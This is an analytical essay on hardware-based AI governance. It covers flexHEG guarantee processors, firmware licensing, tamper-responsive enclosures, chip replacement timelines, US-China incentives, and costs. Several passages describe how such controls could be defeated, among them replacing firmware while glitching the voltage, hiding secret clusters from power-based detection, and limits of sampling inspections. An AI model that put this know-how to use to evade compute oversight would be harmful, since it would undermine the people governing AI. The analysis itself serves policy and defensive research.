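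There is therefore still a case for keeping the most dangerous models private even with controls on chips, and Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities. A developer can wait to publish the weights until covered chips are common, but can't take them back once they are published. Waiting would help only if the remaining legacy machines couldn't run the model, and by then those machines might include gaming PCs.

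## Can existing chips be converted, and how long would replacement take?

Owners could probably add usage checks to many of their existing AI chips within a few years. These checks would show, for example, how much computing a training run has used. Nobody has published a design for an add-on that makes an existing chip require proofs. Requiring proofs would probably take new chips, and the published schedules for much simpler built-in controls already run into the 2030s.

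### The flexHEG design

The most detailed plan for converting chips is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). An early outline, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), proposes a processor on each device that determines whether a job complies with the rules, based on information about the code and its context. *Part II: Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how engineers might build this "guarantee processor". The processor monitors an accelerator and checks its use against agreed rules, while a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The rules can change after installation, but only if enough of the authorised parties sign the update.

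The hardware could check, for example, how many operations went into a model. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, the second chip's total would be 3,000, including the first chip's 2,000. The first chip would then add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although only 3,000 operations took place. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processors would instead keep a separate count for every chip that contributed and send the list of counts with the data. For a million chips, the list would take about 30 MB.

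Another of their methods comes closer to proof-carrying code. The developer describes in advance every operation and data transfer in a job. The guarantee processor checks the description against the rules before the job starts, then recomputes a random sample of the results to confirm that the chip is running the job as described. A small sample can expose large-scale misreporting. If 1% of the results were wrong, 500 random checks would find at least one with 99% probability.

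This works only if the steps don't depend on the data, so it can't cover models that use different parameters for each word. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend logging the operations as they happen, which works for any model but detects a violation only after it has begun. Proof-checking hardware would instead refuse to start the program.

A guarantee processor could run a proof checker, since a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code and the processor's design calls for general-purpose computing. But it would also have to identify exactly which program is about to run and be able to stop it, which not every way of converting a chip would allow.

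### New firmware

Firmware is low-level code that runs inside a device's components. Many chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so owners can't replace it as easily as ordinary software. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU for tasks such as security, and one of them has full access to the rest of the chip. Petrie and Aarne say the security code on these processors appears to be formally verified already.

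In principle, one of these processors could check a proof whenever someone loads a program. Only the manufacturer could install such a feature, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that it works, because the firmware is secret. More realistically, firmware could make the chip depend on a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests adding an early version of this to exported chips. It also points out that today's commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

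Measuring use is also difficult on current chips. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues report in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that commercial GPUs, including the H100, keep no usage records that an outsider could trust. They tested a partial substitute that needs no new hardware, in which an outsider sends the GPU puzzles and times the answers. A GPU busy with something else takes longer to reply. Slow answers can suggest undeclared work, but the test can't identify that work or stop it.

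Updating firmware is the cheapest and quickest option because it needs no new parts. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an online forecast of when such controls could arrive, estimates that a basic version would take months but would lack strong security. Firmware updates may also be the only practical option for gaming cards in people's homes.

A chip already in use will keep working without the new firmware, so the first update depends on the owner's cooperation or an enforceable law. Once a chip needs a licence, a regulator can force later updates by issuing licences only for recent versions.

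### Added and replacement parts

The simplest hardware to add is a card that plugs into the server. It could use an empty storage-drive slot, since some of Nvidia's server trays have eight and may not use them all. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read a GPU's memory directly, so the card could copy a program from that memory and run a proof checker on it. But programs normally go from the server's central processor to the GPU without passing through such a card, so while it could report an unproven program, it would need help from the firmware or another component to stop it.

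A data centre could also replace the module that manages each server. In some newer servers this module is removable, so the main circuit board can stay. The module can already measure power use, which gives a rough idea of what the chips are doing, and engineers might be able to let it read the GPU's memory too. The AI's data doesn't pass through the module, which makes it easy to replace but also makes its readings less reliable.

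Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outside developers to modify. It connects the accelerators in a server to the rest of the cluster, and the latest cards carry up to 100 GB of data per second. Network cards also have their own processors, and Amazon already uses its own cards in Nvidia's systems. A guarantee processor in the card could control the encryption keys that chips need to exchange data with other servers. Thousands of chips could then train a model together only if the guarantee processor allowed it, and in principle it could check a proof first.

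A network card would do much less to control a single server. Eight H100s can run a large open-weight model on their own, and they exchange data through links inside the server. To stop them, the guarantee processor would have to control those links or the chips themselves.

Checks closer to the chip have to handle more data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting one byte takes about 75 operations. An H100's fast links carry up to 900 billion bytes per second, and the chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so encrypting everything on those links would take computing power equal to

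900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of the chip's own. Encrypting the traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11%, but encrypting its slower connection to the wider network would take only 0.5%. This is one reason why the network card is an attractive place to start, even though it leaves single servers uncontrolled.

### A sealed enclosure

Added parts are generally easier to separate from a chip than built-in parts, so Petrie and Aarne would put the chip and the guarantee processor inside a secure enclosure. The enclosure wouldn't check programs or proofs itself.

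A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors whether anyone has opened it. This may be enough if inspectors visit regularly and the owner wants to avoid getting caught. An owner who stops caring about that could open it anyway, so a lasting guarantee needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the chip if someone breaks in. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under the main US standard for this kind of protection. The standard is for cryptographic equipment, and engineers would have to adapt the technology to AI chips, which can each give off 1,200 watts of heat.

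Sealed enclosures also make repairs difficult. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, or almost nine times a day, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. If nobody may open the enclosure, it has to contain spare chips. An enclosure around a whole rack or building is easier to design, but a single breach exposes many more chips.

### Cost and readiness

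Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could develop a working system for $10 million to $100 million. The tasks they list add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, or more if the group attempts sophisticated rules. If the parts turn out to be easy to fit, the system could be deployed within two to four years. If not, deployment would have to wait for chip companies to build the system into new products. They give no price for the finished parts, but suggest that adding 1 to 2% to the cost of a data centre would be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, or 5% if regulation required it.

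FlexHEG's proponents wanted it to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month. It adds that none were active when its forecast, which counts dates from early 2026, was written. A few startups are still developing tamper-resistant parts.

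### How long would new chips take?

Building the checks into new chips would be more secure but take longer. Some years ago, a manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that a modern chip took six to nine months to design, and twice as long if it had to be secure, according to I-Connect007's *DARPA Seeks to Make Scalable On-Chip Security Pervasive*. AI accelerators probably take longer. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that major changes to Nvidia's designs take three years to go from design to launch, and guess that adding flexHEG to all the leading accelerators would take one to four years.

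A proof-checking accelerator should also have a proof that its own design is correct. Lee's Mangrove shows that such a proof is possible for a single-core GPU, but no one has published an estimate of how long one would take for a commercial GPU.

The factory then takes months to turn a finished design into chips. A feature that misses one generation of chips also has to wait for the next, and Nvidia introduces a new data-centre design every one to two years.

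Controls built into the chip are unlikely before 2030, because a change to the chip usually takes more than two years. Nvidia is already shipping its Rubin chips, and the next generation, Feynman, is due in 2028. Even if engineers had a finished mechanism today and Nvidia accepted it immediately, customers couldn't buy chips containing it before 2028. Developers would also need time to install the chips and start using them, which took about a year for the first models trained on Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Since nobody has a finished mechanism, it would probably have to wait for a generation after Feynman. Adding a small controller to the circuit board could take only months, and new firmware a month or two, so short schedules depend on those options.

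Once the new chips are delivered, the old ones still have to be retired. Petrie and Aarne use Epoch AI's data to estimate that a chip generation stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor is launched. They add one to four years for design, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. But owners can still use the old chips to run open-weight models after the leading developers have moved to newer ones. The estimate also depends on computing capacity continuing to grow quickly. If growth slows, old chips stay competitive for longer.

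### From January 2027 to the 2030s

Ansari (2026) gives a similar schedule in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware from "currently deployable" to "speculative". On-chip meters and off-switches fall between these, under "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari estimates that full implementation would take 18 months to 4 years of development by leading chip firms, then another 4 years until deployment is wide enough.

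Ansari takes this estimate from the CNAS report, which is more than two years older. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to make the hardware secure enough, which it considers the main technical challenge. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* attributes to the same report an estimate of 4 to 8 years for fully tamper-proof chips, so the shorter estimate may be too optimistic for the strongest protection. Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the flexHEG report, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than if different people had written them.

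By Ansari's figures, chip firms that began serious work in January 2027 would finish development between July 2028 and January 2031, and coverage would be wide between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The table compares this with the other estimates, all adjusted to the same starting date. The last row uses *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, which allows 3 to 7 years for development and 3 to 5 for replacing the chips in major data centres.

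| Result | Time needed | If work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofits or new firmware, if easy to fit | 2 to 4 years | 2029 to 2031 |
| Chips without flexHEG no longer useful at the frontier | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 |
| Built-in meters and off-switches in wide use | 5.5 to 8 years | Mid-2032 to early 2035 |
| Tamper-proof chips in major data centres | 6 to 12 years | 2033 to 2039 |

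None of Ansari's 20 mechanisms requires a proof about a program, so these dates don't cover proof-checking hardware. Adding and verifying a proof checker would take time beyond the development times in the table. The guarantee also needs much more than wide coverage. The dates assume that firms start promptly, without years of political delay.

The stock of uncovered chips would keep growing while engineers developed replacements. If it kept multiplying by 2.6 each year, as it has recently, it would reach about 210 million H100-equivalents by July 2028, when the fastest development schedule ends, and more than two billion by January 2031. Growth may slow before then because, as Petrie and Aarne warn, AI would start to need a significant share of the world's electricity.

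### Would advanced AI arrive first?

If the fast forecasts are right, advanced AI would arrive before the new hardware was ready. Goldhaber and Omohundro cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in June 2024 that human-level AI was likely by 2027 and would probably lead to superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even on Ansari's fastest schedule, chip firms that started in January 2027 would still be developing the hardware in March 2028.

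Forecasts of general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus are closer to the dates for replacement. In July 2026, the site's forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032, three months after the earliest date for wide coverage and more than two years before the latest. They expected a weaker form of general AI in August 2028.

Forecasts that place AGI later leave much more time to replace chips. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert in its survey expected AGI in 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. The median among superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, was 2047. The survey's definition of AGI was demanding: AI must outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

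Even if the slow forecasts for AGI are right, an AI could help someone cause a catastrophe years earlier, because it wouldn't need to do every job well to do that. A schedule that ends in the mid-2030s therefore seems too slow to rely on, although it would be worth having if progress turned out slower than most Metaculus forecasters expect.

### Could AI speed up the replacement?

Goldhaber and Omohundro argue that AI will make the work much faster. They wrote in 2024 that a software team might spend a year building a system to control an industrial process safely, but that in two years an AI tool might produce a formally verified version in an afternoon. They therefore recommend preparing for future tools rather than putting a lot of effort into building systems with current ones. They expect replacing hardware to be a much larger project than replacing software, but think the same AI techniques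 will help.

They also described a "potential positive scenario" that begins in 2025. People would adapt Llama 4, Meta's next open-weight model, to write verified software and design verified hardware. The world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. Chipmakers would use the AI to produce proven chips for every function, and GPUs would be modified to run only constrained models.

AI's ability to write proofs has improved about as quickly as they hoped. They reported in 2024 that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs in about two years. By 2025, ordinary language models could write many small programs that were proven correct. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

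Existing systems have still not been replaced. The attacks on Firefox in 2026 show that software vulnerabilities remain, and commercial GPUs still run programs without proofs. Goldhaber and Omohundro presented the scenario as a possibility, not as a prediction, but this evidence suggests that better tools are not enough to make companies replace their products quickly.

Some of the design work may also be hard to speed up. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's article who had experience in cryptography said that the field took decades to define concepts that seem much simpler than the attacks and defences Omohundro wants to formalise. Another commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would make a provably unpickable mechanical lock by the end of 2026. Goldhaber and Omohundro had suggested such a lock as a project, and it is far simpler than a GPU.

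AI could probably shorten the time needed to design circuits, write proofs and find mistakes. It would help much less with physical work, such as processing wafers, testing enclosures and installing chips. If development started in January 2027 and deployment took four years, using AI to cut the shortest development time from 18 months to 6 would bring wide coverage in mid-2031 instead of mid-2032. Even if development took no time, the four years of deployment would delay wide coverage until January 2031.

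More advanced AI might also speed up the factories. But an AI that could redesign and run the world's chip factories might be the kind of system the new hardware is meant to control, and it would have to run on machines without proof checkers while it did this work.

Most of the four years of deployment would be spent waiting for owners to replace their chips in the normal course of business, but factories could supply replacements faster. At a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the world's AI computing capacity doubles in about nine months, so factories produce as much new capacity in that time as all existing chips have. If every new chip had the required controls and replaced an old one, data centres could retire all their old chips in about nine months. With the fastest development schedule, they would finish in spring 2029.

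To replace their chips, AI companies would have to go nine months without any growth in computing power and scrap chips that still worked. No published schedule assumes anything like this. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* says scrapping all the old chips would be very expensive, but may be the only option if nearly all AI hardware needs strong guarantees. Scrapping them would still leave the gaming cards in people's homes.

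## What happens if a state refuses to take part?

If a state with dangerous computers refuses to replace them, Tegmark and Omohundro's guarantee fails for every state, including those that replaced theirs. China is the hardest case, because it makes some of its own chips and had about 15% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If that share still holds, China has around 6 million H100-equivalents, nearly 190 times what it would take to repeat Grok 4's training within a year. The United States might also refuse. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

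### Is replacing hardware more stable than a pause?

Goldhaber and Omohundro think a pause in frontier AI development would be unstable because, if the US stopped, China or another country could gain an advantage by speeding up its own work. Omohundro signed the open letter calling for a pause and says pausing would be great if it were possible, but he expects it to cause a short delay at best.

The same reasoning may apply to hardware. Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to replace their legacy machines or keep them. Replacement costs a state 2 units. A state that keeps its machines while its rival gives them up gains 3, and the rival loses 3. The expected damage from an AI catastrophe is 4 for each state if one of them keeps its machines, and 8 if both do. With these invented numbers, the results for A and then B are:

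| | B replaces | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A replaces | −2, −2 | −9, −1 |
| A keeps | −1, −9 | −8, −8 |

If A replaces its machines alone, it pays 2, loses 3 to B and still faces damage of 4, for a total of −9. A does better by keeping its machines whatever B does, since it gets −1 instead of −2 if B replaces its machines and −8 instead of −9 if B keeps them. B is in the same position, so both keep their machines and end up with −8, although both would prefer the −2 they would get if both replaced them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Goldhaber and Omohundro see the same trap in a pause.

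But one state's legacy machines might be enough to cause the full damage of 8. In that case the table becomes:

| | B replaces | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A replaces | −2, −2 | −13, −5 |
| A keeps | −5, −13 | −8, −8 |

Now each state does best by copying the other. If p is the probability that B replaces its machines, A should replace its own when

−2p − 13(1 − p) > −5p − 8(1 − p),

which means when p is above 62.5%. Nobody has to force states in this position to take part, but each needs good evidence about what the other is doing.

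Replacement could also be more stable than a pause if it set a state back less. In the first table, suppose the advantage of being the only state to keep legacy machines is 1 instead of 3. Each state then does better by replacing its machines, whatever the other does. A pause gives up every new system, whereas proof-checking chips would run any program that has a proof, so a state that adopted them might fall only slightly behind. But a chip that required a safety proof for a language model would stop today's AI, and a government would see that as much like a pause. States could agree more easily on weaker rules, but those rules would guarantee less.

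Omohundro hopes that hardware can solve such dilemmas by binding several parties at once. For example, A's chips might enforce a restriction only while B's chips report that they are enforcing it too. This would rule out the outcomes in which the two states choose differently. Of the remaining outcomes, both would prefer −2 to −8. The arrangement could discourage members from leaving, but it wouldn't bind a state that never installed the hardware.

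### What could China build alone?

Suppliers could cut off most countries that refused, because very few countries can make AI accelerators. China can, though not yet in the numbers it wants. By Epoch AI's count, Huawei sold about 1.3 million AI chips between 2022 and 2025, with the combined computing power of 0.7 million H100s. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

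Huawei's chips are also much slower than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950DT, due at the end of 2026, has a rated speed of 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, about half that of an H100. Nvidia's Rubin chip, released at about the same time, is 17.5 times as fast as the 950DT. Even the Ascend 980, which Huawei plans for 2029, would be less than half as fast as Rubin.

Huawei makes up for this by linking large numbers of chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Together they would match about 80,000 H100s, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in about five months at the efficiency assumed earlier. DeepSeek intends to use the site to run models rather than train them, and Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia's chips for training. But slow chips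 are mainly a commercial handicap, and would do much less to stop a state willing to pay for the extra chips and electricity.

Memory may be a tighter limit. AI accelerators depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of each other. No Chinese manufacturer can yet make it in volume, and US rules bar the three big foreign producers from selling it to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). The largest Chinese memory company, CXMT, has reportedly begun trial production of HBM. It already makes around 300,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month and could double that with the factories it is building or planning. If CXMT learns to make HBM reliably, the shortage may not last long.

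China also obtains foreign chips illegally, and nobody knows how much smuggling has gone undetected. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report, *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). That would buy 100,000 H100s at $25,000 each, but servers contain other expensive parts, so the real number was probably lower. The case may overlap with the $3 billion in suspicious trade through Malaysia that Epoch AI found. Even if it doesn't, the two would total at most 220,000 H100s, a small part of China's total but several times what Grok 4's training would need.

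Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in other countries instead of buying them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department said it would restrict chip shipments to Southeast Asian countries whose data centres Chinese companies use, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The rented machines would be easier to replace than those in China, because their host countries might take part even if China didn't.

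### The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act

China has already objected to the possibility of hidden controls in American chips. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could remotely track or disable the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed out that US lawmakers were calling for exported chips to include tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The following week, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that no chip should have a built-in off switch, because hackers and hostile states could use it too.

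The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft would let a company track its chips through inspections, signed statements, or signals from the chips themselves. One way to check a chip's location is to time its signal. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message and receives the chip's signed reply five milliseconds later, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, so it can't be in China. The reply doesn't show which program the chip is running.

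In March 2026 an industry group that includes Nvidia called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. At the end of November Nvidia announced it would require some cloud companies outside the US to use its tracking software. Days later the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

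The Chinese government probably sees these events as confirming what its regulator suspected in 2025. A proof-checking chip would give its designers far more control than a tracking device would, because it could block programs from running. China would be unlikely to accept one from Nvidia on trust, and the US would be just as unlikely to accept one from Huawei.

US export policy creates another obstacle. The same defence package includes a measure to block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. This may slow Chinese AI, but it gives China no covered chips to replace its legacy ones. To get China to take part, the US might have to offer it better chips with proof checkers in exchange for its old ones, which would reverse part of the current policy. Adding controls to the chips China already has would avoid this problem, but China would have to agree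 to that too. Petrie and Aarne mention this option for countries that can't buy Nvidia's latest generation.

### What can proofs settle between rivals?

Suppose an American company designs a chip and claims that no outside message can switch the chip off unless the American and Chinese governments have both signed it. At present, a Chinese buyer would have to take the company's word for this. If the company published the circuit design and a formal proof, Chinese engineers could check the proof with software they had written themselves. They wouldn't need to trust the proof's author, even if it were a rival government or an AI. This is an advantage because the two governments trust each other so little.

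The engineers would still have to check exactly what the proof establishes. A chip could satisfy this specification but contain a timer that switches it off after three years, because a timer isn't an outside message.

The proof also covers only the design, and the factory may have built something else. The buyer could open some of the chips to check. If 1% of them had an extra circuit, opening 300 at random would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one, provided that inspectors could recognise the circuit. If only ten in a million had it, the chance would be about 0.3%. Sampling therefore protects fairly well against a plan to shut down a country's AI industry, which would require sabotaging a large share of its chips. But it works poorly against a state that makes its own chips and leaves the proof checker out of a few thousand, particularly if it never shows those chips to inspectors.

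A state also has unlimited access to the chips in its own buildings. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone replaces a chip's firmware, then disturbs the voltage as the chip checks the manufacturer's signature. A chip without protection against this may accept the false firmware.

FlexHEG, the plan to attach a guarantee processor to each accelerator, deals with part of the trust problem by making the processor's design public. Petrie and Aarne point out that countries may not agree on any inspector to see inside their AI programmes. They want the processor to check the rules automatically without revealing how a model works, and outsiders to be able to confirm that it contains no hidden surveillance or controls. Because chip companies keep most of their designs secret, Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the processor in a separate block with a published design. Both sides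 could then examine the part that enforces the rules, though not the rest of the chip.

### Who controls the rules after installation?

FlexHEG would require a minimum number of authorised parties to sign each update, and that number could vary with the kind of update. This would stop one government from secretly changing the rules, but the parties would have to agree on how many signatures to require.

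Suppose five governments have keys and any four can approve an update. No single government can block an urgent repair, but four of them can impose a rule on the fifth. If all five have to approve, none can be forced to accept a rule, but any one of them can block the repair. The US and China would probably both insist on a veto. If engineers then found a flaw in the proof checker, it would remain until both governments agreed to fix it, even if one of them was secretly exploiting it.

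A veto would be more dangerous if the chips needed regular licences and both governments had to sign every renewal, because either could then shut down the other's AI industry by refusing. China feared something very similar about the H20. Chips could instead keep running under the last rules that everyone approved. That would remove the threat, but also an easy way to punish a member that cheats. A majority might also use an update to change the approval rules and abolish a veto, unless that change required everyone's consent.

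Governments would also have to agree on the specification. Neither the US nor China is likely to let the other help write rules for its military computers, and a rule against designing weapons would interfere with work that both armed forces consider essential. If they exempted military computers, a state could sign the agreement and still, in effect, refuse to take part, because some of the most dangerous machines in the world would not be covered.

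### How far have the US and China got?

In September 2026 Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first round that month, and the two governments scheduled the next for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

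The proposed topics are modest compared with what universal replacement would need. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, suggests that the two sides first define a "major risk", then agree which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side doesn't report them. Even this may take a while. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each country would first need domestic rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents.

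Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also said that both leaders favoured at least minimal safety measures, but when a reporter asked what those would be, he replied that they hadn't discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

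Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. That seems right for any agreement to replace the two countries' chips. The incident channel could still be useful preparation. It would give both governments practice in judging whether the other's reports are honest and in defining terms, which they would have to do before a proof-checking chip could enforce a rule.

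### Could a state hide its machines?

A state that refuses openly has no need to hide its data centres. DeepSeek's data centre plans for Inner Mongolia are public, but other countries can't close a data centre just because they know about it. They could attack it, and Omohundro expects data centres and chip factories to be likely targets if AI leads to extensive warfare. But few governments would want to start a war to enforce a safety standard. Detection matters more when a state claims to take part but secretly keeps some of its legacy machines.

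Large sites are difficult to hide because they use so much electricity. A server with eight H100s needs roughly 10 kilowatts, so the 32,000 H100s that could repeat Grok 4's training in a year would need about 40 megawatts, plus more for cooling. Ansari reports that inspectors could look for this power use in electricity records or detect the heat with infrared images. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, the same job would need only about 1.5 megawatts after three years. A single server running an open-weight model uses about as much power as a few electric ovens.

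Electricity use also can't show what the computers are doing. A centre for weather forecasting or molecular simulation can look much like one that trains AI. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but it used data from inside cooperative data centres, such as how busy the chips were. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. Ansari also found no published estimate of how often a method based on power use alone would raise a false alarm.

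That missing number matters because secret sites would be rare. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings with heavy, steady electricity use, and ten of them contain secret AI clusters. A method that detects 95% of the clusters and wrongly flags 5% of the other buildings would flag about 509 buildings, of which nine or ten would contain clusters. Inspectors could visit all 509 if the country let them in, but otherwise they would have little evidence beyond the list.

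Advanced chip factories are probably easier to find because they are large, take years to build, and need specialised machines that only a few companies make. But finding every factory wouldn't reveal the chips already produced, which use no electricity and give off no heat while stored in a warehouse.

Ansari argues that a treaty should aim for the kind of assurance that the International Atomic Energy Agency provides for nuclear material, where inspectors are likely to find evidence of cheating. This is a sensible aim, because a government that expects to be caught may decide not to cheat. But a state could still keep a secret cluster, so this assurance can't establish that every dangerous machine is covered.

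### How long will the leverage last?

If a state refuses, outsiders have some power over it as long as it depends on them for chips. Ansari argues that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies dominate advanced chipmaking, and that this period may end before the controls are ready. Ansari cites CNAS estimates that built-in meters and off-switches would not be in wide use until between mid-2032 and early 2035, even if chip firms began work in January 2027.

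China could be largely independent of foreign AI chips by 2030. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86% of the country's AI chip market by that year, up from less than half in 2025, according to 田 in *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？*, a Chinese-language article about Huawei's plans. If the forecast is right, a threat to withhold foreign chips would affect only about a seventh of that market. The threat is already becoming less effective. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, although he thinks China is probably many years behind.

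Control over the machines that make chips may last longer. A Chinese company backed by Huawei has built a prototype of an advanced lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, but analysts think the company will take several years to match the output of the Dutch firm ASML. The US defence package would press the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales of such equipment. These restrictions could delay China's independence in chipmaking, but they also give it another reason to make its own equipment.

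If China becomes independent in chipmaking, it could also weaken the leverage over other countries. Huawei supplies only limited numbers of chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home, but it is already exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. If its production catches up and its chips have no proof checkers, any country that refuses to take part will be able to buy chips from Huawei.

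## Who would have to agree and pay, and how did earlier worldwide replacements go?

Even after a country agreed to take part, its government would still need companies, researchers and households to make, buy and use the new hardware. Replacing the world's AI accelerators would cost roughly $1 trillion at today's prices, and replacing PCs and phones as well would cost about three times that. None of the closest precedents has fully replaced the older technology, even after decades in one case.

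### Whose consent is needed?

Tegmark and Omohundro would put the legal duty on companies that provide powerful hardware. That could work for new chips, but customers own the chips already in use, and many other people own the programs that run on them.

| Party | What it would have to do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Redesign their products and let outsiders examine them | Trade secrets, time, and customers who want unrestricted chips |
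| Foundries (chip factories) | Turn away designs without a proof checker | Orders, and some of their customers' confidentiality |
| Cloud companies | Scrap working chips and refuse programs without proofs | Money, capacity, and customers who can't supply proofs |
| Other owners, from universities to gamers | Hand in or convert their machines | Property, and the freedom to run what they like |
| Software makers | Supply proofs for old and new programs | Speed of release, and any product they can't prove safe |
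| Legislators and regulators | Write the specification and pay for inspections | Public money, and the freedom to make exceptions quietly |

The first two rows include few companies, so they are the easiest to negotiate with, though any of them could hold up the whole project. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. These companies would also benefit from a law that forced owners to scrap old chips, because it would create demand for new ones. PC makers already see Windows 11 as a source of new sales. In May 2026 HP told investors that about 30% of its installed base still ran Windows 10, and the head of its PC business called this a "tailwind" for sales, according to Windows Latest's *HP admits 30% of PCs still run Windows 10, rejecting Windows 11* (2026).

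Owners have more reason to resist. Some cloud companies have borrowed billions of dollars with their chips as collateral, and a ban on using those chips would reduce the collateral to scrap value. American owners could argue in court that the government was taking their property and owed them compensation.

Software makers are the hardest group to deal with because there are so many of them, and some stopped maintaining their programs long ago. If a university laboratory depends on simulation code that a student wrote ten years ago, someone would have to prove that the code meets the specification, or the laboratory would have to stop using it. AI may eventually write such proofs cheaply, but until then a strict rule would block a lot of harmless software.

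### What would it cost?

At about $25,000 for an H100, 40 million H100-equivalents would cost

40,000,000 × $25,000 = $1 trillion.

Newer chips give more computing power for the money, which would lower the figure, but servers, cables and installation would raise it.

Recent spending gives a similar answer. The Financial Times put the 2026 investment plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion. If 60% of that goes on servers and their chips, and these four companies buy two thirds of the world's supply, the world spends about $650 billion a year on such equipment. Capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year, so about 62% of today's stock is less than a year old. Replacing all of it would therefore cost about 1.6 times a year's purchases, or a little over $1 trillion. The assumed shares are rough, so the true cost could easily be half or twice as much.

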